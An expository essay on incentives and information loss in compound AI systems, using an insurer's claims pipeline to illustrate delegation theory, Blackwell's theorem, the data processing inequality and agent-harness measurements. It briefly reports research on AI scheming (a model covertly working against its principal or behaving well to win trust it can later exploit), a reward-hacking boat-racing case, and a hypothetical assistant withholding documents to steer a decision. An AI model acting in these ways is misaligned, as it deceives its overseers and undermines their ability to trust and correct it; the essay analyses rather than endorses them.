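# Incentives and information in AI systems whose components feed each other

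## Systems built from components, and why economics applies to them

In a compound AI system, several components work on one task, and some take the output of others as their input. A component may be a language model, a search tool, a database or a program that plans and acts by itself. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2026), a survey of more than 220 papers, describes such a system as a function f(L, C, D) of its language models L, its other components C and the design D that connects them. Economics is relevant to D because one part of the system makes decisions based on what another part supplies. Economists have studied this arrangement among people since the 1970s and call it delegation.

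For example, a travel insurer might use three components to decide whether a policy covers a claim. A retriever searches the insurer's documents and returns five passages. A summariser turns the passages into a paragraph. A decider reads the paragraph and answers "pay" or "refuse". A customer claims for a flight lost to a strike. The general terms cover strikes, but an endorsement, a page the insurer added to the policy later, excludes any strike the union had announced before the customer booked.

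Value can be lost at each hand-off, the point at which one component's output becomes another's input. The retriever may rank the endorsement sixth and leave it out. The summariser may receive the endorsement but drop the exclusion to keep the paragraph short. The decider may receive the exclusion and still get the dates wrong. Options can also be lost. If the summariser's template offers only "pay" and "refuse", the system never requests the booking date from the customer.

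Suppose that 1,000 of 2,000 claims fall under the exclusion. The retriever finds the endorsement in 900 of them, the summariser keeps the exclusion in 810, and the decider applies it correctly in 729. Each component succeeds nine times in ten, yet the insurer wrongly pays 271 claims. A flawless decider would prevent 81 of these payments. The other 190 claims reach the decider with no mention of the exclusion, so spending more on a decider that reads only the paragraph would not help it distinguish them from claims the insurer ought to pay.

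### The system as a graph

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, a method for tuning compound systems, write such a system as a directed acyclic graph: a set of nodes C₁, …, C_K, one for each component, joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point. An arrow from C_i to C_j means that C_j receives the output of C_i. Each component computes

y_k = C_k({y_i : C_i is a parent of C_k}; v_k),

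where y_k is its output, its parents are the components with an arrow into it, and v_k stands for whatever the designer can set, such as a prompt, the model's weights or the choice of model. The designer looks for the settings v that give the highest average of R(x, f(x; v)). Here x is the input to the whole system, f(x; v) is what comes out at the end, and R scores the result. The retriever's passages have no value of their own in this formula. They matter through what the decider does with them.

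A component is upstream of another if its output reaches the other's input, either directly or through other components; the other is downstream. In the insurer's system, the claim goes to all three components, and arrows also run from the retriever to the summariser and from the summariser to the decider. No arrow runs from the retriever to the decider, so the decider doesn't receive the retrieved passages themselves. With that arrow added, the decider could correct a bad summary, but its input would be longer.

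Real systems often don't fit a fixed, acyclic graph. The arrows may change from one input to the next, which Wu and colleagues allow for. Chen and colleagues describe a research assistant that can go back for more documents before it finishes its answer. This creates a loop, but drawing the second search as a second node makes the graph acyclic again.

### The vocabulary of delegation

A principal is a party that delegates a task. An agent is the party that carries it out, with information or actions that the principal cannot fully see. The insurer is the principal of the whole system, and the decider stands in much the same position towards the retriever on which it depends. (AI engineers use "agent" for a program that plans and acts on its own. A plain search index can be an agent in the economist's sense without being one in theirs.)

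Delegation can run through several layers. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares components that call other components to the subagents of agency law. Kolt asks whether a subagent should disclose what it has found only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human at the top, who usually knows less about the subagent than the appointing agent does. At the insurer, a claims manager sees the verdict and the decider sees the paragraph, but neither sees the passages that the retriever left out.

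Economists divide what the principal cannot see into two kinds. Hidden action, also called moral hazard, is when the principal cannot see the agent's effort or choice. For example, a summariser that receives five passages cannot tell whether the retriever ran one broad search or four narrow ones. Hidden information, or adverse selection, is when the principal cannot see some relevant property of the agent. The retriever's index may lack every document added since March, for example, and nothing in the passages would reveal it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also lists non-verifiability, where the parties can observe a fault, such as poor summaries from an insurer's vendor, but cannot prove it to a court or regulator.

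An information structure determines which signal a decision maker sees in each state of the world. In the figures above, for example, the paragraph mentions the exclusion in 81% of the claims where it applies and in none of the others. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into an outcome and payments. For example, the insurer could run two retrievers from different vendors, have each report its confidence, use the passages from whichever reports higher confidence, and pay that vendor only if a later audit confirms the decision.

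### What counts as an incentive

An employee's incentives are pay, promotion and the risk of dismissal. For a component, "incentives" can mean its training objective, the objective in its prompt, or the interest of the firm that owns it.

The training objective is the measure that the developer's algorithm used to adjust the component. A developer may have trained the retriever to return passages that resemble the question, and the summariser to write paragraphs that human raters liked. A component trained this way can score well but defeat the developer's purpose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The system earned points by circling the targets and never finished the race.

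A prompt can also state an objective, such as "keep every exclusion". This differs from promising a reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found that incentive wording in prompts had no detectable effect on success.

A component's owner also has incentives. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers a buyer who sees only the finished output, while the seller's system chooses the model and the number of tokens, the fragments of text by which firms measure and bill a model's work. Billing for computation then creates moral hazard. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) model the AI agent itself as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task. They acknowledge that this conflates agents with their providers to some extent, and their own evidence suggests the same. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse at complex engineering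 tasks, its creator Boris Cherny attributed the decline to two design changes that let the model set the length of its own reasoning and made medium effort the default. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret these changes as raising the provider's profit. But people at the firm made them, so the episode is not evidence that the model weighs revenue against cost.

All of these can affect a single component and conflict with one another. In the insurer's summariser, the training may favour readable prose, the prompt may require every exclusion, and the vendor may charge a fixed price per summary and so save money whenever the model processes less text.

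### Shared goals, shared labels and rival goals

Much of the economics depends on how far the components' goals agree, and it helps to keep three situations apart.

In the mildest case, the components have the same goal but different information. Suppose the insurer trains all three on one score, the share of correct decisions. The retriever has still searched thousands of pages, while the decider has read one paragraph. LaCroix points out that even an agent whose incentives are identical to the principal's can act in ways the principal does not want if the two have different information. Payments can't fix this, because the goals already match. A better channel between the components would help, as would a better choice of what to send through it.

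Components may also share a stated goal while their developers train them on different measures. Every vendor promises correct claims decisions in its brochure, but one trained its component on resemblance to the question and another on raters' approval. Wu and colleagues observe that individually well-tuned components may still work badly together, because the upstream component may lack information about which inputs help the downstream one. Since no component has a rival aim, the remedy is to change what the training measures.

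Components can also have different goals. Suppose the customer's own AI assistant now selects the documents and submits them to the insurer. It is an upstream component like the retriever, but its goal is to get the claim paid, and it may leave out the endorsement for that reason. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) links this to the economic theory of senders and receivers, in which a sender with private information steers a receiver by revealing it selectively. An AI system that selects and frames options can do the same. A wider channel helps little when the assistant chooses what to send, so the insurer needs an independent check or terms that reward disclosure.

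How much a principal can safely delegate also changes. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a principal who shares the agent's values should be willing to delegate every decision only if she totally trusts its beliefs. If their values differ, the requirement becomes near-perfect alignment. But when she delegates only one type of problem, a moderately misaligned agent can be worth using if it is accurate enough or can reach enough options that she cannot.

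### The case for a principal-agent reading

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that the economic framework should become the standard. They define a delegated system as a principal and a set of sub-agents. The principal splits the task and assigns the parts. Each sub-agent produces an output from its own local context and whatever task-specific information it obtains. The principal sees these outputs and combines them into a single outcome, for example by a vote. The definition suits a supervisor model with a team of workers. It fits the insurer's chain less well, because there a human engineer divided the work and the decider is only the last step, but the engineer can be treated as the principal.

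Information asymmetry has three sources in their account.

- **Limited context windows.** A language model works from a bounded amount of text at a time, so what a sub-agent has read stays private unless something passes it on.
- **Unobservable policies.** A policy is the rule by which a model turns inputs into outputs. An engineer may be able to read off the millions of numbers that encode it, but seldom the computation that they carry out.
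- **Unseen reasoning.** A supervisor usually gets a sub-agent's answer and perhaps an explanation composed afterwards, and not the reasoning that led to it.

They argue that time and context limit how much monitoring is practical. A human who checks every step may take longer than the task itself. A supervising model can keep checking for longer than a human, but its context window limits how much it can read. Ten sub-agents that each fill a 200,000-token window have read two million tokens between them, and a supervisor with a window of the same size can take in a tenth of that. They add that if monitoring required no resources, there would be little reason to delegate in the first place.

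This half of the argument is strong, partly because it doesn't depend on any claim about motives. A designer can reduce the first source by passing on more text, but can't eliminate it.

The other half concerns conflicting goals, and the evidence for it is narrower. Rauba and colleagues rely on research into scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue aims that their principals do not share. They translate its varieties into economic terms. A model that secretly works against its principal now is a case of hidden action, while one that behaves well to win trust it can exploit later is a case of hidden information about its type. The translation is apt, but much of the evidence behind it comes from simulated settings in which a model faced replacement or a clash of goals, and the best-studied principal is a human. They describe the extension to a supervising model as forward-looking. None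 of this establishes that an ordinary summariser has an aim of its own.

### Why a component is not an employee

Economists assume that an agent compares payoffs and chooses the best. Rauba and colleagues anticipate doubts about applying this assumption to language models. They reply that it often suits models better than people, because developers train models to optimise objective functions. This argument confuses the training algorithm with the model it produces. The algorithm raises a score, but nothing guarantees that the trained summariser weighs payoffs when it produces text.

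Experimental results are mixed. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by expected return and a measure of risk, answering with a single token. The models rejected plainly inferior options and ranked the rest consistently. But moving an option to another place in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly worse third option could shift the strength of preference between the other two. Because a one-token answer leaves no room for deliberation, the results may not carry over to models that reason at length. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as proof of a stable utility function. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models did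 respond to payoffs set by contracts, whereas Su found no effect from wording.

Kolt raises a simpler difficulty. Incentive design relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and when they cause harm, the problem is often competence rather than motivation. For example, offering a bonus to a customer-service system that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case would not make it more accurate.

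A designer also has powers that no employer has. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield contrast human agents, who have their own utility functions, with AI systems, whose goals are set by the designer and which would therefore seem to need no inducement to behave well. Buchanan and Foster used fine-tuning, further training that adjusts a model's weights, to give an open model preset attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched the targets. An engineer can also run a retriever on 500 old claims overnight and compare the results with the known answers.

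Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield dispute this contrast. A system acts on the reward its designer wrote down, which routinely differs somewhat from what the designer values, because nobody foresees every circumstance and some goals are hard to specify. When the two differ, the system and the designer are each succeeding by a different standard, and one may do so at the other's expense. They call such systems "weakly strategic", a term that applies even if the system isn't plotting anything. Rewriting a component also requires owning it. The insurer can retrain its own summariser, but it can only negotiate with a vendor, who will rewrite the vendor's component to suit the vendor's own interests.

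So some parts of the theory apply better than others. The part about information applies in full. The decider loses the 190 claims without a mention of the exclusion whether the upstream components are scheming, badly trained or just a keyword index, because the value of a signal depends on the receiver's decision and not on the sender's motives. The theory of hidden information also applies where that information concerns ability, since a weak retriever's passages can look much like a good one's, and trial runs on old claims are an easy form of what economists call screening. The analysis of mismatched measures requires an optimiser, which the training process provides.

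Payment for effort is the part that needs care. It applies to firms without much adjustment, and to training when the payment enters the reward. It applies to a deployed model only as far as experiments show that the model responds to payment. Rauba and colleagues split a mechanism into a decision rule, which limits what can happen, and a transfer rule, which assigns rewards and penalties. If the insurer's software blocks payment on every strike claim until it has looked up the policy's endorsements, that decision rule holds regardless of how the retriever was trained or what its vendor's interests are. A bonus for finding the endorsement is a transfer rule, and it works only if it reaches a firm, a training process or a model whose behaviour changes in response.

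## When information lost upstream cannot be recovered

Even a flawless decider would wrongly pay the insurer's 190 claims whose paragraphs leave out the exclusion. David Blackwell proved a general version of this result in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), and his theorem is the place to start when asking whether a later component can make up for the loss.

### Blackwell's theorem

A signal is a garbling of another if somebody who holds the other one could produce it by discarding detail or adding noise, without looking at the world again. The summariser's paragraph is a garbling of the summariser's input, provided that the summariser consults nothing else. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, define garbling with two sets of probabilities. P(ω|θ) is the probability of signal ω when the state of the world is θ, and Q(ξ|θ)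 is the probability of signal ξ from a different source. Q is a garbling of P if a single rule g satisfies, for every state θ,

Q(ξ|θ) = Σ_ω g(ξ|ω) P(ω|θ).

The rule can involve chance but not θ, so whoever applies it needs only ω.

The comparison also requires a measure of value. For a decision maker with prior beliefs ρ(θ), who gets utility u(a, θ) from action a, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, use the standard one:

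V(P) = Σ_ω max_a Σ_θ u(a, θ) P(ω|θ) ρ(θ).

For each signal, the decision maker takes the action that is best on average, and V(P) is the resulting expected utility over all signals. Blackwell's theorem states that Q is a garbling of P exactly when V(Q) ≤ V(P) for every set of actions, every utility function and every prior.

One direction has a short proof by simulation. A decider that holds the original signal ω from P can apply g to it, which yields the garbled signal ξ with the same probabilities as Q in every state. It can then act on ξ as the best user of Q would, and do equally well. Since this is only one way to use P, the best use of P is at least as good as the best use of Q.

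The converse is harder to prove. Suppose no rule g turns P into Q. The signals one can make from P form a closed set, which is convex because a mixture of two rules is also a rule. Q lies outside this set, so a hyperplane separates the two. The hyperplane's coefficients, one for each message-state pair, can serve as payoffs in a decision problem where the action is to name one of Q's messages. Someone with Q does strictly better in that problem than anyone with P.

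The ranking requires agreement across all decisions, so it is incomplete. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) notes that many pairs of signals cannot be ranked. For example, one summary may keep the exclusions and drop the dates while another does the reverse. Neither is a garbling of the other, and which is better depends on the decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, contrasts the universal ranking with a signal's value for one fixed decision problem. An engineer building a claims system usually needs the value for one problem, but the universal ranking matters more to someone building a general-purpose summariser, who can't foresee which decisions its summaries will serve.

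Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to language models that vote or debate. The outcome depends only on the information the models hold between them, so it is a garbling of that information. No voting or debating rule can therefore lead to better decisions than an ideal decision maker could reach with all of the information. This result doesn't establish how close a real component could get to that limit.

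### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a parallel result about bits. The mutual information I(Y;M) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning M. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let Y be what the decision depends on, C the context that an upstream component receives, and M a message that it makes from C alone. Then

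I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C).

To prove this, expand the information that C and M jointly carry about Y in two different orders:

I(Y;C) + I(Y;M|C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C|M).

Somebody who already has C learns nothing more about Y from M, so I(Y;M|C) = 0, where the bar means "given". The loss I(Y;C) − I(Y;M) therefore equals I(Y;C|M), which is never negative. The loss is zero when M keeps everything in C that bears on Y, whatever else it discards. For example, if C is a forty-page policy and Y is whether it covers strikes, a two-word summary M can keep all the information about Y.

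### An example with four states

Suppose a claim can be in one of four equally likely states. The policy either includes the endorsement or doesn't, and the customer booked either before or after the union's announcement. The upstream component has the full state, which is 2 bits, but reports only whether the policy includes the endorsement, so 1 bit is lost. The table shows the share of correct decisions for three downstream tasks.

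| Task | No report | Report of the half | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach the right edition of the policy terms | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay or refuse | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Name the state | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Attaching the right terms requires knowing only which half the state is in, so the lost bit doesn't affect that task. A component that must name the state, perhaps to file the claim under one of four codes, falls from a success rate of 1 to 0.5, because two equally likely candidates remain. Compared with guessing, the full state raises the success rate by 0.75 and the report raises it by only 0.25, so two thirds of the value of information is lost.

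The pay-or-refuse task is odder. The exclusion applies in just one state, where the policy includes the endorsement and the customer booked after the announcement. With no report, the decider does best to pay every claim and is right three times in four. With the report, it is always right when there is no endorsement and right half the time when there is one, which comes to three in four again. The report carries about 0.31 bits about whether the exclusion applies, yet it is worth nothing here. (This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a wrong payment cost twice as much as a wrong refusal, the report would have value, because the decider would refuse whenever it saw the endorsement.)

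The amount of information a summary keeps doesn't measure how useful it is, which matters for anyone who wants to score summaries without testing them on a task. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, study systems in which a small "compressor" model summarises a long text for a larger "predictor" model. They estimate the mutual information between text and summary from how much more probable the summary is given its own text than given the other texts in the sample. In their tests, information per token tracked downstream performance closely, with a correlation of −0.84 against perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But with N texts the estimate can't exceed log N. For twenty patient records the limit is about 4.3 bits, and a summary that contained only the patient's name could reach it, even though it couldn't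 be used to answer any medical question. The measure may be good for a first screening of compressors, but it can't replace testing them on the decision their summaries are meant to inform.

### How a downstream component can recover the loss

If the downstream component, which must name the state, also has its own access to the date in the booking system, it recovers the whole loss even though the upstream report is no better than before. Either the date or the report alone would let it name the state correctly half the time, but with both it succeeds every time.

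To generalise, let S be whatever the downstream component has besides the message. Its total information is

I(Y; M, S) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;S|M).

If the component makes S from M alone, the second term is zero. Rewriting the message, or passing it to another model with no other information, adds nothing about Y. To recover what was lost, the downstream component needs information from the world that does not pass through M. To undo the loss for every possible decision, M and S together must be at least as informative as C in Blackwell's order. A single decision may require much less, because the component only needs to distinguish states that call for different actions. For example, a decider that only pays or refuses does not need the booking date when the policy has no endorsement.

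Different supplements can complete the same report. If the report separates states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4, the full state can be recovered by adding a source that separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, or one that separates 1 and 4 from 2 and 3. Neither source is a garbling of the other, so there is no single smallest supplement. *Selling supplemental information* (2025) constructs a supplementary signal that reveals the full state when combined with the signal already held, and shows that merging any of the supplement's messages prevents the combination from doing so. A designer who trims a supplement to save tokens can therefore lose the ability to recover the full state.

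The decider can get new access to the world by running its own search or looking up the policy file. C doesn't limit such a search, so the search can also find facts that the upstream component never had.

The component may already have **side information** that supplies what the message lacks, possibly in its weights if it is a model. For example, if the insurer trained the decider on old claims, the decider may have learned that policies sold after a certain month include the endorsement.

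In the four-state example, the decider only has to ask the source one question, about the date. Asking is harder in the insurer's system because the decider can't tell which claims to ask about. Only 810 of the 2,000 paragraphs mention the exclusion. Of the 1,190 that don't, 190, or about one in six, belong to claims that the insurer should refuse. Rereading the passages would recover at most 90 of these, because the retriever never found the endorsement for the other 100. Checking the complete policy for all 1,190 claims would save money if it caught all 190 and each check cost less than about 16% of an average wrong payment.

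**Redundant upstream signals.** A second retriever that also succeeds nine times in ten would find 90 of the 100 missing endorsements if its failures were independent of the first one's. It would find none of them if both retrievers searched an index that lacked those endorsements.

Redundancy can also compensate for a summary that hides where each item came from. Immorlica and colleagues compare a "source-aware" learner, who sees each signal and its source, with a "source-blind" learner, who sees only the signals, as in many summaries written by language models. Suppose one source in ten is always right and the rest are coin flips. A source-aware learner with 22 signals will probably see one from a reliable source, and answers correctly about 95% of the time. A source-blind learner can only treat each signal as 55% likely to be right, so it needs about 270 signals to reach the same accuracy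 by majority vote. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if the average source is at least ε away from being useless, the source-blind learner needs at most on the order of 1/ε times as much data to catch up.

The proof covers two states and assumes that no source is systematically misleading. If some sources always report the truth and others always report the opposite, a learner that knows which kind of source sent a signal needs only one. For a learner that doesn't know, the two kinds can cancel out, and then no amount of data helps. The proof also requires signals from separate draws, so a retriever that runs the same query ten times on the same index supplies only one signal.

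### Closed and open systems in *The Reasoning Trap*

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, a preprint by a single author, applies the data processing inequality to multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Let E be the evidence and O_t the agents' combined output in round t. If the system is closed, the outputs form a chain E → O₀ → O₁ → …, and Theorem 1 states that

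I(E;O_{t+1}) ≤ I(E;O_t).

Shin describes a closed system with four conditions. The agents share one set of parameters, they receive the evidence only once, each round depends only on the previous round and the parameters, and the protocol treats the agents symmetrically when it combines their outputs. The inequality needs only the second and third conditions. Shin concedes that shared parameters aren't necessary, since debaters built on different models still can't have more information about E than O₀ had.

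Many real systems don't meet even these two conditions. If the original documents stay in the transcript, every agent can reread them in every round, and Shin places such protocols outside the theorem. Theorem 1 also concerns information about the evidence, not about the right answer. If a second model learned a relevant fact in training that the first did not, its answer can be better than the first model's even when it carries less information about the evidence.

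The inequality is strict only when I(E;O_t|O_{t+1}) > 0, so Shin's claim in the theorem that it is strict whenever a step merges different outputs is too strong. Suppose each output carries a random reference number and the next step deletes it. The step merges outputs that differed only in that number but loses no information about E. The same distinction applies to Shin's result that a vote among K options carries at most log₂ K bits about the evidence. A pay-or-refuse vote carries at most one bit, but the decision in the four-state example requires only one well-chosen bit.

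Theorem 2 covers open systems. If each output consists of the entire previous output plus new material A, generated with direct access to the evidence E, then information about E never falls, because adding a variable can't reduce mutual information. Keeping the old output is therefore enough to prevent a decline, whatever A contains. Information about E increases only when A holds something about E that the old output lacked, which is why access to the evidence matters. A system that trims its context to make room for A no longer satisfies the theorem's assumption. Shin's own remedy fits that assumption only loosely. One role drafts an answer, another asks questions about it, and a third checks the answer against the evidence. The checker can remove or qualify unsupported claims, so the earlier output may not survive intact.

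Shin tested these ideas with GPT-4o, now an old model, on 300 scientific claims from the SciFact benchmark. The test measured the "faithfulness" of each answer by splitting it into separate claims and scoring how well the evidence supports each one.

| Protocol | Accuracy | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no debate | 0.588 | 0.349 |
| Debate (DebateCV) | 0.517 | 0.200 |
| Debate with majority vote | 0.536 | 0.006 |
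| Questioning without renewed access to evidence | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| Questioning with renewed access to evidence | 0.482 | 0.343 |

Renewed access to the evidence brought the faithfulness score back to 98% of the no-debate level, but accuracy stayed about ten points below that of the single answer. The most direct comparison for recovery is between the two questioning protocols. The one with access to evidence scored 13 points higher on accuracy and higher by a smaller margin on faithfulness. Voting's near-zero faithfulness score is partly an artefact, because a bare verdict contains no claims to check. Shin also acknowledges that the score doesn't estimate mutual information, so the experiment is at most consistent with the theorems. A replication on 1,000 Wikipedia claims doesn't settle whether lost information can be recovered, because its questioning protocol generated its own evidence.

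### Readers with limited capacity

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the reader can use everything it receives. The proof by simulation depends on this, because the holder of the original signal must be able to garble it. A model that receives 200 pages could in principle summarise them, then answer from the summary. If it doesn't, or summarises badly, it may do better with someone else's summary than with the full text.

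He et al. found that summaries can sometimes improve accuracy. On LongHealth, a set of synthetic clinical records, answers based on summaries from compressors with 7 to 8 billion parameters were 4 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's answers from the full records. The compressors were given the question in advance, so they could discard irrelevant material. On FinanceBench, a set of company filings, answers based on the summaries were 97% as accurate as those based on the full text. A newer model may read long records better than GPT-4o did, which would shrink or eliminate the advantage on LongHealth.

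The same experiments also fit the theorem in that a stronger predictor could do little about a poor summary. Enlarging a Qwen-2.5 compressor from about 1 billion parameters to 7 billion improved accuracy on LongHealth by 60%, while enlarging the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by at most 12%. Among the summaries with compressor errors, 36.3% contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer, and 30.4% left out details the answer required.

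A designer has to weigh what a summary leaves out against what the reader would overlook in the full text. The same trade-off arises when a designer divides a task among several agents instead of giving one agent the whole context. Sending the summary with a way to open the original limits both losses, but the reader must then recognise when to open it.

Blackwell's theorem also concerns one decision maker at a time. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) studies settings in which people learn from one another's choices, and finds that a signal that is better in Blackwell's sense need not be better for all of them. Better signals can change what earlier participants do, which changes what later ones can infer from their actions. An upstream component with a different goal may also discard information on purpose.

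### Estimating what a signal is worth

The value formula requires the probabilities of every state and signal, which an engineer seldom has. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, estimate the value from past cases instead. Let R(V) be the average payoff of an ideal decision maker who sees signal V, and let D be the decisions that some person or system already makes. The extra value of V is

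R(D, V) − R(D).

The method treats the existing decisions as a signal, because any information the decision maker has used should show up in what it decided. An analyst collects cases with the decision, the candidate signal and the true state. One algorithm learns to predict the state from the decision alone, and another from the decision and the signal. For each case the analyst finds the best action under each prediction, scores both actions against the true state, and averages the difference in scores. The analyst needs to check the predictions on cases the algorithms haven't seen, since an overfitted algorithm would make a useless signal look valuable.

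Applying the method to each stage in turn can show where information is lost. Suppose the insurer runs it on the 2,000 claims, with a payoff of 1 for each correct decision. The decider's verdicts alone support 1,729 correct decisions. Adding the summariser's paragraph raises this to 1,810, adding the retriever's passages instead raises it to 1,900, and adding the full policy file and booking date raises it to 2,000. The decider therefore failed to use information in the paragraph in 81 cases, the summariser dropped the exclusion in 90, and the retriever missed the endorsement in 100. If the passages had raised the total no higher than the paragraph did, money spent on a better summariser would be wasted.

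A positive estimate shows how much an ideal reader could gain, but actual readers may gain much less. In an experiment on house prices, Guo and colleagues gave 421 participants predictions from one of two AI models of similar accuracy. The first model used two features that the participants couldn't interpret, so its estimated extra value was more than twice as high, at a 4.61-point reduction in percentage error compared with 2.00 for the second. Yet participants cut their errors by 6.24 points with the first model and 5.96 with the second. The gap widened to 6.94 against 5.31 when an explanation highlighted the features that carried complementary information. In a study of deepfake detection, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value, but the decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%.

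The estimate also depends on the algorithm that learns from the signal. If the algorithm can't extract an exclusion from a long passage, the passage will appear worthless even though a better algorithm could use it. The analyst can only value signals for which records exist. The insurer would discover the retriever's 100 misses only by going back to the full policy files, because the passages don't show that a page is missing.

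## What is lost when language-model agents hand over their work

A log of an agent's run records what reached the model, so it omits anything the surrounding software removed first. For *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) therefore stored every tool result twice, once complete and once as the model received it. Their agent diagnoses faults that the researchers planted in running software. It reads traces of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and must name the container (an isolated environment for a program) that caused the fault. Every part of the system works towards the same answer, so any loss of information comes from the hand-offs, not from conflicting aims.

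### Five boundaries inside one agent

The code around a model, which engineers call its harness, runs the tools, limits the number of steps and controls which text the model reads. Sehgal and colleagues identify five boundaries along the path the evidence takes.

| Boundary | What the harness does | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Tool to model | Cuts long results at a fixed length | It cut 34% of results and left all of those as broken data |
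| Model to action | Limits each worker's steps | 51% of 554 workers stopped at exactly the limit |
| One turn to the next | Drops older conversation | In one comparison, keeping 150,000 characters instead of 80,000 raised token use from 303,000 to 545,000 |
| Worker to final verdict | Passes on only what the worker recorded | 98 of the 554 workers passed on nothing |
| One run to the next | Keeps nothing, by design | None |

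Evidence is lost at two of these boundaries. The cut deletes part of a tool's result, and a finding that a worker doesn't record never reaches the component that writes the verdict. That component can't distinguish a worker that found nothing from one that failed to report. The step limit stops workers early, so some evidence is never gathered. Keeping more of the conversation only made the run more expensive.

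The tools returned JSON, a text format that lists named fields in a fixed order. The harness kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result, so what the model lost depended on where it appeared in the text. Across 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 results. Within the cut results, one list of containers reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while another reached it in only 4.7% because it came later in the text. The model's context window had plenty of room for both, since the largest prompt filled less than 6% of it.

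The cut kept the list covering processes that start during the trace and removed the one covering containers already running. The agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults that start a new process, but only 0 to 24 of 60 in containers already running. The missing list could explain this difference, but faults in running containers may also be harder to find.

To distinguish between the two explanations, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness, then restored the cut while keeping everything else the same. The table shows their results for faults that started a new process. The figures for the amount of work are medians.

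| Harness | Correct | Tool calls | Computations | Findings per computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 | 0.61 |
| With the cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 | 0.34 |
| With the cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Fields in reverse order, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 16 | 0.61 |

Reversing the fields was expected to lower accuracy by moving the culprit process into the deleted part. The process did vanish from every listing, but the agent still named it each time. The process produced 14% of all kernel events, so it appeared at the top of every table the agent computed for itself. Finding the culprit this way took 43% more tool calls but did not reduce accuracy.

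The agent has no such route when the culprit is quiet. In a trace from a real deployment of 21 containers, the cut deleted all 128 records in the list that held the evidence. The agent named the culprit in three of six runs with the repaired harness and in none of five with the cut. If the cut made no difference, chance alone would put all three successes in the repaired group about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the cut reduces accuracy. Sehgal and colleagues treat the effect on accuracy as an open question. They studied one harness, one model and one kind of task, but two of the seven agent frameworks they examined also cut by position: langchain-core keeps the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and smolagents deletes the middle of anything over 20,000.

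### One agent against several

A designer can avoid hand-offs by using a single agent. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent systems under the same limit on "thinking tokens", the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. In their theoretical argument, they apply the data processing inequality to the messages between agents.

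They used questions that require several linked facts, from the FRAMES and MuSiQue datasets, and four models: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single agent received the whole token budget in one call. The five multi-agent designs divided it as follows:

- In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next.
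- In the subtask design, workers solve separate parts at the same time.
- In the roles design, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the full question.
- In debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

All but the ensemble end with an aggregator that writes the final answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models and datasets.

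| Token limit | Single | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

At 100 tokens the models hardly reason, so we can learn little from that row. At 1,000 tokens the single agent leads every other design by at least three points. At 10,000, three of the five designs come within a point of it, so "match" describes the result better than the title's "outperform". The sequential design stays about four points behind. It is also the design most comparable to the single agent, because it takes one line of reasoning and turns the intermediate steps into messages.

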